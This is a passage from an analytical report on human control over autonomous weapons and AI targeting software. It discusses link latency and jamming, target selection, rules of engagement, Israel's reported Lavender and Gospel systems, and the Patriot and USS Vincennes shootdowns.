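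Suppose a weapon dives for 20 seconds before it hits, and the operator needs 8 seconds to notice a child near the target and 6 to decide. If the signal takes 2 seconds each way, she stops the attack with 2 seconds to spare. If it takes 5 seconds each way, she is 4 seconds too late, even though her button works and she made the right decision.

Stopping a weapon may also take more people than armed forces plan for. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the safe number of people:

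N = vehicles + payloads + 1

where a payload is something the vehicle carries, such as a weapon, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one weapon then needs three people. This is almost the opposite of the fan-out formula, because Murphy and Burke wanted somebody to be free to notice when something goes wrong.

The link between operator and weapon may fail completely, and an enemy has good reason to make it fail. The weapon then follows the instructions people programmed for loss of contact, which may be to return, stop, destroy itself or carry on. Self-destruction over a town could harm people below, and returning may lead the enemy to the launch site. Every option except carrying on also lets an enemy defeat the weapon by jamming the link. Commanders therefore have a strong military motive to let the weapon carry on, even though the operator could no longer stop it.

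In the launcher example, suppose an operator with a veto stops three quarters of the wrong attacks on the largest mission. The chance of at least one wrong attack then falls from 45 to 14 per cent. If jamming cuts the link after three hours and the weapon carries on, the chance rises to 31 per cent. If the weapon instead ends its mission when it loses the link, the chance is 7 per cent, but it has searched for half the planned time and will probably have found fewer launchers.

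### What a weapon does when it selects a target

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon use the word "select", but few explain it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from the word's ordinary meaning, to choose between alternatives. In NATO doctrine, this choice takes place over most of the targeting cycle. Political leaders approve categories of target, staff and lawyers check the candidates, and just before the attack someone confirms that the object in view is the one on the list.

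No weapon in service today could realistically do all of this by itself. An autonomous weapon does only the last part of the process, matching objects to a category that people have chosen. On this account, a missile fired at one particular radar does not select a target, even if it uses a sensor to home in, because a person has already chosen that radar.

Sari uses the Israeli Harpy as a real example of selection. The Harpy flies to a set area and circles, comparing radar signals with a stored library of hostile air defence radars. It dives when it finds a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The feature it detects, an active hostile radar, also makes the object a lawful target.

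Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on another Israeli product, the SPICE-250 guided bomb, which recognises targets from images. Normally, a person assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari's hypothetical version searches for several types of vehicle, ranks those it finds and divides its attacks among them. It identifies vehicles by learned visual features, which are only a proxy for the facts that make a vehicle a lawful target, so its matches are less reliable than the Harpy's.

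The distinction matters for the duty to verify targets. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether a given kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is one. A commander can decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets, but she cannot confirm that a particular object is a hostile radar before it has been found. Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification when the weapon is activated.

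The same problem affects proportionality, because nobody can weigh the danger to civilians around a target whose location is unknown. Sari sees three options. People could make the assessment once the weapon has found a target, which would slow the attack. The weapon could make the assessment itself, but current systems aren't capable of this. Or the weapon could abort the attack whenever it detects possible harm to civilians, which would make it much less useful in war.

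### Must agency lie before activation or during the attack?

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) looks for human control in the whole process that leads to an attack. She starts from the premise that people make choices long before a launch that shape what a weapon can strike. NATO's council, for example, approves broad sets of targets before the targeting cycle begins. Drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, she concludes that autonomous technology could reduce human control but won't inevitably do so, and might even increase it by giving people a better picture of the situation.

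*A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux's (2026) monograph for the US Army War College, takes the stronger position that people are always in control of autonomous weapons, because they decide when and where to use them and an activated weapon acts entirely within the parameters people have given it. It concludes that American policy should not fixate on what an operator can do after activation. Deveraux argues that if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, that planning supplies the judgement required for launch. Deveraux would add restrictions on targets and situations, and a checklist for each mission.

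Both premises are true, but they do not show that people are "always in control". Parameters determine how a weapon responds to what it encounters, and the outcome depends just as much on what it encounters. The commander in the launcher example set every parameter in all four missions, but had far less control over the result in the largest one. People also design and place landmines, but they do not control whether one kills a farmer ten years later. The conclusion follows only if the planners also know well enough what the weapon will encounter. Deveraux's restrictions and checklist make sense only if this is sometimes in doubt.

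Boulanin and colleagues disagree. They argue that the law requires judgements about the circumstances at the time of an attack, and that the circumstances can change after activation. In their view, somebody must therefore be able to update the judgement and act on it, and involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. Their argument also depends on an unstated premise that a supervisor would notice the change in time. They concede that people are bad at supervising autonomous systems, so they do not want supervision to be the only safeguard.

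The ICRC's recent position lies between the two. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful, and that by definition nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active. It concludes that the user must assess, at activation, every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period. The ICRC calls for tight limits because no one could make such an assessment without them. Sari objects that the duty to verify applies to a particular object and continues after activation.

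Sari may well be right about the law, but the objection makes less practical difference than it seems to. The commander who has just surveyed her stretch of sea has good grounds for every strike the weapon could make there in half an hour. When a commander knows less, someone must be able to intervene after activation, whatever the legal theory. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often commanders know enough. Three cases show how much this varies.

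When a ship's missile defence system faces a salvo from several directions, supervising each shot is close to impossible, so human control depends mainly on planning. Planning is easier here because incoming missiles are military by nature, their speed and course set them apart from most other things in the sky, and the crew can warn aircraft away. But both planning and supervision failed in 2003, when the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft. Boulanin and colleagues attribute this to operators who could not regain their grasp of the situation in time, and quote an officer's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crew can intervene most effectively by switching the automatic mode on and off as the traffic changes. Deveraux classes missile defence as human-machine teaming instead of the use of an autonomous weapon, but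 this classification does not change who could have prevented the mistake.

Relying on planning is much harder to defend when a weapon loiters over a town. Even a weapon as selective as the Harpy may find a radar beside a school, and its library of signals contains nothing about schools. The planners chose the type of target, but they could not judge the surroundings of a radar that nobody had located. The argument for supervision holds here, provided that the operator can see the street and stop the dive. An operator who sees only a symbol on a map has no basis for deciding whether to intervene. The commander would then have to shrink the search area until she knows every street in it, or not launch.

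When a drone's link is jammed, how far the strike reflects human judgement depends largely on when the jamming starts. If the operator has already picked out a particular tank and the drone is two seconds from impact, her judgement is recent and concerns that tank. She can no longer call off the attack, but neither can someone who has fired a shell. If the drone was still searching when the link failed, no one has judged the object it will strike. If a commander approved a wide area because an operator would be watching, that reason no longer holds. Boulanin and colleagues say that users who face a capable enemy have to plan for jamming and rely more on other controls. Unless the drone ends its attack when it loses the link, the commander in effect has to ask before launch whether she would approve the same mission with nobody watching.

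### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming has become an everyday problem for drone pilots in the war in Ukraine. They steer small explosive drones over a live video link, which jammers near the front often break in the last few hundred metres of flight. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Developers on the Ukrainian side have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software on the drone follows it on camera and steers towards it, with or without a link.

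Kateryna Bondar described this practice for CSIS in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and it does not show how often the pilot had marked the right target.

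Terminal guidance of this kind is not target selection in Sari's sense, because the pilot chose one object among those on the screen and the software did not compare it with others. By the test used in this report, the pilot had agency over the attack if the picture was good enough to judge by, since a different judgement would have sent the drone at another target or stopped the attack. The only control she gave up was the ability to change her mind in the final seconds.

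Small changes to the software could turn guidance into target selection. The tracker may lose a lorry behind smoke and lock on to another that looks similar. A pilot may also mark a tree line instead of a vehicle and leave the drone to find a target there. Even with the SPICE-250, users decide under their own policy and rules whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another, according to the manufacturer.

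Claims that a weapon has already crossed this line need careful reading. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions used in Libya in 2020 had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if this is accurate, it does not show that the munitions carried out the whole selection process themselves. Evidence about a particular strike is hard to obtain because jamming cuts off the video at the moment that matters and the explosion usually destroys whatever the drone recorded. Footage from a second drone overhead can show what was hit, but investigators would also need the pilot's last picture to know whether the object hit was the one she had marked.

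## Orders, organisation and decisions spread over many people

Even with a good picture and a working link, a drone pilot can call off an attack only if her orders allow it. Authority to refuse is the last of the five conditions of agency, and it depends more on the organisation than on the equipment. When the duty officer in the command post rejects a target, her superiors may drop it, but they may also demand a written explanation or give the target to a colleague who will approve it.

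### How orders take away discretion

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces whom they may attack, in what circumstances and with how much force. They can support or prevent an officer's refusal to approve a target. If the rules require two independent sources for every target, the duty officer can reject a target that has only one, and her commander has little ground for complaint. If the rules treat everything on the software's list as a valid target unless someone proves otherwise, she can still reject a target in the software but will rarely have a permitted reason to do so.

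Commanders may also set a casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths that an officer of a given rank may accept in one strike without asking someone more senior. A low threshold protects civilians, because a senior officer then has to consider the strikes expected to kill the most people. But staff may come to treat any number of deaths within the threshold as acceptable. If an officer objects that eight deaths are too many for one lorry driver, her superior can answer that the limit is ten. The proportionality rule requires a judgement about each attack, and setting a single number for a whole class of targets makes it easier to skip that judgement.

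An accepted error rate weakens objections in a similar way. Once a commander has accepted a list with one wrong name in ten, a reviewer who points out that some names are wrong tells him nothing new. She would have to show that a particular name is wrong, which takes time and permission to investigate.

A target quota discourages checking because each rejected target leaves the unit one short. Renic and Schwarz describe in *Crimes of Dispassion* how American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Troops often treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy, and an American medic later called the body count "a real incentivizing of death". Rewards for speed also discourage checking. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an American targeting expert who could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. A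 superior who counted only approvals would consider this a great improvement, whether or not the expert had caught any errors.

The personal cost of refusing matters too, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that an officer faces the same reprimand for approving a wrong target as for rejecting a valid one, but that her superiors discover only 1 in 20 wrong approvals and every mistaken rejection. Let q be the probability, in her view, that a target is wrong. If she wants only to avoid a reprimand, she rejects the target when

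0.05q > 1 − q

which means when q is above about 95 per cent. She would approve a target that she thought was probably a family home. Most officers care about more than reprimands, so the figure exaggerates the effect, but it suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's character. If her superiors investigated enough approvals to find half of the wrong ones, she would reject any target that she thought more than 67 per cent likely to be wrong.

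### Individual mistakes and deliberate policies

An officer who approves a wrong target may have made a mistake or done what her organisation wanted. In one unit, for example, orders might require reviewers to check every entry against a second source, but a tired reviewer skips the check. In another, the commander might have told reviewers to approve everything above a certain score because he needs targets and accepts that some will be wrong. The logs of both units could look the same, with the target approved after a few seconds.

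Investigators can often distinguish individual mistakes from a deliberate policy by looking at many decisions. Individual mistakes tend to vary between people and to increase late in a shift. A deliberate policy produces similar results for all reviewers, and those results change on the day the order changes. A written order, if one exists, is better evidence.

Shorter shifts, a better display or training against automation bias might help the tired reviewer. They would do little for the unit with the approval order, because its reviewers are doing what their commander told them to do. That unit needs a different order and, if the old one was unlawful, an investigation of whoever gave it. Training the reviewers instead would treat the commander's decision as a weakness in the reviewers.

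Some cases fall in between. A commander may set a pace without asking how it affects reviewers' checks, and so cause errors he did not choose. This may be negligence at first, but if he maintains the pace after reviewers warn him that they can't keep up, the errors become part of his policy.

### One threshold from design to attack

Many of the choices that limit an officer come long before her shift. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* that people have to build in human agency at every point from before development to the review after use, not only at the end of the targeting process. Conn and Bode (2025) set out a detailed version of this life cycle in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*. Its nine stages come from a research group they both belonged to at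 the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE.

These stages can affect a setting such as a confidence threshold. For example, a hypothetical program scores every man in a district from 1 to 100 for how likely he is to be a fighter, and lists those who score above the threshold.

Before development, staff write a requirement that the program should miss as few fighters as possible. In doing so, they already favour a low threshold, although nobody has mentioned a number. During research and development, labellers mark examples of known fighters to train the program. If the labellers include drivers and cooks, the program will give other drivers and cooks higher scores. The procurement office then buys the program with the supplier's default threshold of 90. Testers measure how often the list is right at that threshold, and lawyers review their results.

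The framework's fifth stage, "considering the human", covers training and the fit between people and system. At this stage, designers decide that the screen will show names without scores, and instructors teach officers that a listed man is a fighter. At the political stage, ministers decide that forces may attack fighters of any rank. At the operational stage, a commander who is running out of targets lowers the threshold to 70. The duty officer becomes involved only at the tactical stage, when she receives a name and has a minute to consider it. At the final stage, review, investigators find her approval in the log.

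Suppose the district has 100,000 men, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and the reviewers have 60 working hours between them. At a threshold of 90, the program lists 40 per cent of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of the other men. At a threshold of 80, it lists 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.5 per cent of the others, and at a threshold of 70, it lists 80 per cent and 2 per cent.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Other men listed | Share of names that are right | Review time per name |
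|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 800 | 98 | 89% | 4 minutes |
| 80 | 1,200 | 490 | 71% | 2 minutes |
| 70 | 1,600 | 1,960 | 45% | 1 minute |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 doubles the number of fighters on the list but multiplies the number of men who are not fighters by 20. The list is now four times as long and most of the names on it are wrong, so the officer has less time to check each name when she needs more. Her screen looks the same as before, and she may remember from her training that about nine in ten names were right.

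The commander's decision added more than 2,600 men to the list, but he did not judge any of them individually. The duty officer considered one man but did not know what being on the list now meant. Bode's idea of distributed agency applies here to people as well as machines, since labellers, designers, testers, lawyers and ministers each settled part of the decision. None of these people had both the knowledge and the power that this reference's test requires for the attack on that man.

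Such gaps are easy to miss because most people see only their own stage. Chiodo highlights integrators, the often neglected people who connect developers with users in political and military organisations. In this example, an integrator would be well placed to warn the commander that nobody had tested the program at 70. Legal review may also miss the problem, because lawyers who approved the program at 90 have not considered it at 70. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* attributes the difficulty less to a system's design or initial assessment than to how forces use it during targeting.

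Conn and Bode's framework addresses this with five activities that continue throughout the life cycle, including risk assessment, repeated testing and the transfer of knowledge and responsibility between stages. For the threshold, this could mean a short record of who set it, why, and what share of names were correct at that setting in that district. Anyone who changed the setting would have to fill in a new record, which officers would see. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) adds that the life cycle is not a series of steps, because questions of agency and accountability arise throughout it. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) accordingly addresses policymakers and developers as well as users.

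The life-cycle account has the same weakness as relying on planning before a launch. Conn and Bode argue that there is more scope for human control towards the start of the timeline, where people still do everything by hand. This is true of control over the system, but a developer knows nothing about the man a force will attack three years later. Early control can only determine whether someone later has a fair chance to judge him.

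### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most prominent dispute about such choices concerns Israel's operations in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Most of the public detail comes from the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, whose reports rely heavily on anonymous Israeli personnel. Nadibaidze and colleagues present these reports alongside official statements.

Some facts do not depend on the anonymous sources. In 2019 the Israeli military created a targeting division to produce targets faster and in greater numbers. Aviv Kochavi, then the military's chief of staff, said in 2022 that it identified as many targets in a month as it previously had in a year. The military has acknowledged using AI tools to help identify targets. By its own count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. An Israeli colonel told the Jerusalem Post that the military could now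 assemble new targets faster than it attacked them.

How people used the software is much less certain. According to the reports, a system called Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another system, Where's Daddy, tracked whether listed people had entered their homes. Intelligence staff reportedly checked samples of Lavender's list for about two weeks and stopped when a sample appeared to be 90 per cent accurate. After that, personnel reportedly treated the list as an order and spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. A source who described work with Gospel said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated, and that nobody had time to examine a target in depth.

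The Israeli military disputes this account. In June 2024 it said that Gospel and Lavender are "merely tools" for cross-referencing existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. It also says that operational and legal advisers examine Gospel's suggestions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds confirming that a listed person is male could formally count as the human who identified the target. One analyst of the case suggests that the developers intended Lavender as a store of intelligence, but that personnel may have used it to validate targets. System logs could resolve much of this disagreement, but the military has not published them.

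If the reports are right, reviewers were limited more by their instructions than by the time they had. Checking a person's sex can catch an error only when the software has marked a woman. It cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civilian, even if the reviewer has 20 minutes. The Guardian reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 people. If one in ten was wrong, about 3,700 of them did not belong on the list. This figure is rough because the sample's size and method are unknown, and the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. But whoever accepted the 90 per cent figure and ended the sample checks would have accepted errors on that scale before any reviewer saw a name.

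Other reporting suggests that the main problem was the rules commanders set. Earlier doctrine reportedly limited the designation "human target" to senior military leaders. After 7 October, according to +972's sources, the designation covered all suspected operatives, and commanders accepted far more civilian deaths per strike, including 15 or 20 for a junior operative. In December 2024, the New York Times reported, based on interviews and military records, that an order issued on 7 October had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed, but said that its forces followed the law. The evidence for the exact thresholds still comes from the reporting.

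Israel also struck homes before it used these systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite UN figures of as many as 742 people killed in their homes during the 2014 operation in Gaza. They attribute the later destruction to how people used the systems within a wider context of doctrine and institutional culture, not to the systems' technical characteristics.

This explanation is persuasive, but the software also mattered. Previously, staff worked laboriously to verify that someone was a senior operative, confirm his address and find out when he was at home. If they had kept doing this for each man, permission to attack every operative would have had less effect. Commanders decided who counted as a target and how many civilians could die with him, and the software apparently supplied enough names to apply those decisions on a large scale. A stricter rule could have saved lives without any change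 to the program, while a more accurate program would have left both decisions in place.

### Moral agency and misplaced blame

Renic and Schwarz argue more broadly that autonomous weapons erode both the moral agency of those who use them and the moral status of those they target. They rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how ordinary people come to take part in mass violence. Subordinates become more willing to condone an act when a legitimate authority approves it, which Kelman calls authorisation. When the work becomes routine, people make fewer decisions and have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation leads perpetrators to stop applying ordinary morality to their victims and to stop acting on their own values.

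Renic and Schwarz see the same processes in autonomous weapons. Operators defer to software they believe is superior, responsibility is split among designers, programmers and users, and a human target becomes a pattern in data. They point to the American drone programme, which officials first justified as a response to confirmed, highest-level terrorists. Standards fell as strikes became routine, and Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

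The philosopher Deane Baker and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller object that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only carry out human intentions or rules. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that people can keep control and responsibility when they use a system to extend their own will. Renic and Schwarz call Baker's and Heller's claims true but incomplete, because developers train these systems instead of writing every rule, and war is too messy for them to work consistently as intended. This reply holds when a commander does not know how the weapon will behave, but it is weaker when the commander has tested the weapon and set tight limits.

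Their historical evidence points less clearly to technology than their conclusion does. They acknowledge that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly at the policy level, and that many accounts describe intimacy and psychological strain in drone use. This suggests a person's place in the organisation may matter more than the weapon. The argument about dehumanised targets also does not apply to a system that attacks only incoming missiles.

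People who had little influence over an attack may still receive the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Investigators of a wrong strike can easily find the duty officer, whose name is next to the approval, but they need to do more work to find out who lowered the threshold and who removed the scores from the screen.

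Conn and Bode propose questions that could correct this. They ask whether the user had enough training on the interface, could keep up with the data and understood the system's limits. If not, they think it may be unreasonable to hold the operator or even the commander accountable, and responsibility may belong to people at earlier stages. They also want testers to report any system that seems to turn its users into button pushers. These questions should not excuse an officer who knew that a target was unlawful and could have refused. But an officer may feel little responsibility when she approves a target and then receive most of the blame, so the worries of Elish and of Renic and Schwarz can apply to the same person.

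### Whether AI adds to older problems

Armies divided the work of killing among many people long before they had computers. A gunner fires at coordinates from an observer he may never meet, under a plan that somebody else approved. In the Second Boer War, British forces measured success by a weekly "bag", a count of people killed, captured and wounded. Renic and Schwarz concede that systematic killing in war precedes autonomous weapons. They also cite a finding that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. On this view, the remedies are still better orders and protection for those who refuse to follow them, and AI does not need special treatment.

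Bode, Huelss and colleagues take the middle position that people's interaction with AI decision support both introduces new problems and solidifies existing ones. To show that software adds to the problems, researchers would have to hold the organisation constant. In an experiment, reviewers could receive the same target files with the same planted errors, labelled as the work of either a program or intelligence staff. Half of each group would work under a quota. If reviewers under the same orders missed more errors in the files labelled as the program's work, the software would have an added effect. Shereshevsky found that Israeli personnel approved strikes more readily on information from human officers, which counts against a general tendency to defer to machines but does not show what those personnel would do under a quota.

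Military records could also help, but only where the software changed and the rules did not. In Gaza, according to the reports, commanders loosened the rules and stopped checking samples of Lavender's list within weeks of each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The May 2021 operation offers a partial comparison, because Israel was already using Gospel, apparently under stricter rules. If harm per strike was much lower in 2021 than in 2023, this would suggest that the looser rules contributed to the increase, although the two wars differed in many other ways.

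Software may also remove a form of resistance that older hierarchies had. When a commander lowers the standard of proof for human analysts, dozens of people have to apply the new standard, and some may object, slow down or report him. If he instead lowers a program's threshold from 90 to 70, the target list becomes four times as long without any analyst having to agree. Kelman's account of routine would predict fewer objections, because fewer people face the decision. An armed force could test this by recording how many people knew of each threshold change before the first attack under it, and how many of them had the authority to reverse it.

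## How the variables act in combination

The commander who lowered the program's threshold left his reviewers with more wrong names and less time to check each one. An officer could cope with a poor list if she had an hour for each name, or with a minute per name if nearly all the names were right. The danger comes from having both problems at once. An assessor using a checklist of separate factors might miss this and record two moderate problems.

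### Four relations between variables

One variable can worsen the effect of another. A duty officer whose satellite picture is four days old could ask for a new one if she had an hour, but with only a minute she has to rely on the old one. The short deadline makes the outdated picture more dangerous, and fixing either problem would reduce the harm done by the other.

One variable can also compensate for another. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan shifted more of the work of protecting civilians to the planning stage. For example, staff used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity in an area looked like. The American research organisation CNA (2018) found that these efforts reduced civilian casualties, apparently without making the missions less effective. Soldiers still had to decide quickly, but better knowledge partly made up for the lack of time. Such compensation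 has limits, since knowledge of an area does not help a soldier whose orders forbid him to hold fire.

One variable can keep people from noticing another. If the reviewers in a unit approve everything, nobody finds out that the commander would overrule a refusal. If training then makes the reviewers more sceptical, they will start to refuse and the commander will overrule them, so the unit may seem to have got worse although the commander has not changed.

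A single cause can change several variables at once. Jamming a drone's radio link can cut off both its video and its stop command, so the operator loses knowledge and power together. A planner who counts the video and the stop command as separate safeguards will overestimate how safe the mission is. A better camera or stop button would not help, because both would still depend on the same link.

### Schwarz's three limits

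Elke Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* is an earlier attempt to connect such variables. It describes three limits on the moral agency of people who operate AI-enabled weapons. The cognitive limit is that people tend to reason automatically and to treat an opaque machine as the expert. The epistemic limit concerns what an operator can know. She can intervene sensibly only if she recognises something in the system's output that fits a mental model she has already built through experience. The temporal limit is that the machine works faster than she can follow, and its recommendations create a sense of urgency.

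In this account, each limit makes the others harder to overcome. Speed favours automatic reasoning, which tends to ignore missing evidence, so a hurried operator is less likely to notice how little she knows. Frequent software updates keep her from building a good mental model, so she has little reason to contradict a machine that seems to be the expert. Schwarz also cites a warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that the ability to change a machine's course is not enough if people lack the information to decide whether they should. In this report's terms, such people have power over the outcome but lack adequate knowledge.

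Schwarz is right that these limits reinforce one another, but writes much more about time, knowledge and independence than about orders or an officer's authority to refuse. Schwarz also gives little weight to ways of compensating for the limits, which may be why Schwarz doubts that people can keep enough control to make a morally meaningful decision. For example, a commander can limit a weapon to a small area for half an hour, and an armed force can retrain its operators after each update. How strongly the limits affect one another is also uncertain, as experiments on time pressure have had mixed results.

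### Why an average hides the failure

A simple calculation shows what can go wrong when assessors score the conditions separately. Assume that a reviewer can catch a wrong target only if she has time, knowledge, independent judgement, power and authority, and that each condition holds for 80 per cent of targets. If the conditions are independent, all five hold with a probability of

P = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

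If a new order then reduces authority to 0.1, the result falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 4 per cent. The average of the five scores falls much less, from 0.80 to 0.66.

| Scores for the five conditions | Average score | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 33% |
| Authority at 0.1, the others at 0.8 | 0.66 | 4% |
| All at 0.66 | 0.66 | 13% |
| Authority at 0.1, power at 0.8, the others at 1 | 0.78 | 8% |

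Averaging the scores wrongly implies that a high score in one condition can make up for a low score in another. The second and third units in the table have the same average, but reviewers in the third are about three times as likely to be able to catch a wrong target. In the last row, the armed force has raised time, knowledge and independence to perfect scores by spending heavily on staff, displays and training. Its average is almost back to 0.80, but its reviewers still lack at least one condition for 92 per cent of targets. Restoring authority to 0.8 would have reduced that share far more.

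Multiplying the scores is correct only if the conditions are independent, which they rarely are. If all five always held or failed together, 80 per cent of targets would meet all five. If each failed for a different 20 per cent of targets, no target would meet all five. The share of targets that meet all five could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent.

A common cause such as workload will usually produce something in between. Suppose that half of the targets arrive in quiet hours, when each condition holds 95 per cent of the time, and half in busy hours, when each holds 65 per cent. If the conditions are independent within each period, all five hold for 77 per cent of targets in quiet hours and 12 per cent in busy ones. The overall figure is 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the conditions were fully independent. But most of the failures occur when the unit is busiest, and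 an annual figure would not show this.

Correlation also makes a second reviewer less useful. If each of two reviewers independently has a 33 per cent chance of meeting all five conditions, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one of them does. The gain shrinks if both look at the same old picture. If a single order removes both reviewers' authority over 90 per cent of targets, adding reviewers under that order cannot raise the chance above 10 per cent.

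### A Patriot battery and a British aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry that identified eight contributory factors, several of which were in place before the aircraft took off.

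The Patriot's computer used broad criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria covered missiles available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

A single shipping delay may have deprived the crew of two sources of information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry believed the poor connection might also have made it harder to obtain the codes for one of two methods of recognising friendly aircraft.

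The other method relied on an encrypted signal that the Tornado should have answered automatically. The aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. A procedure existed to compensate for this fault, but without a warning the airmen would not have known to use it.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for a missile, and the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the crew. The aircraft did not respond to the encrypted signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed in self-defence. They had power over the outcome, and the published summary mentions no order against waiting. But they had little time and little knowledge, and their training discouraged them from doubting the system.

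The inquiry's firmest conclusion was that the attack would not have happened if the Tornado had answered the encrypted signal. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting was the change most nearly within the crew's control, but it could have killed them if the missile had been real. Whether they should have waited depends partly on how often such alerts were genuine. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign with some 41,000 coalition flights. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for these conditions.

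The US Central Command gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the Tornado's equipment and finding that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful for prevention because repairing only the aircraft's equipment would leave the next Patriot crew with the same criteria and training.

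Better communications might not have been enough either. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. If they were all looking at the same faulty track, their agreement added little evidence that it was one. According to Ricks, the military took more than 20 months to release these findings. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, says there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. The public record therefore does not show which single change would have saved White.

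Some operators did have grounds for doubt. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a witness named Riggs describes Patriot operators who saw missiles on their screens that were not real, some of which were friendly aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the weapons expert Philip Coyle argues that crews who cannot tell a missile from an aircraft need much stricter rules of engagement. Such rules would compensate for poor identification without improving it, but would also put crews in more danger from real missiles.

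### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's statements with recordings from the ship's combat system, Aegis.

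| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending the code that air traffic control had assigned | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet, same code | An operator sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | One officer says it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises his hand to acknowledge this |
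| 06:53 | 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain shortly afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet and still climbing | Several people later recall about 7,800 feet; the ship fires two missiles |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that read the codes stayed pointed at the airport. The mistaken report seemed plausible because of earlier intelligence warnings about F-14s at Bandar Abbas and a possible attack that weekend. Somebody labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the commanders' large screen, which could not show altitude.

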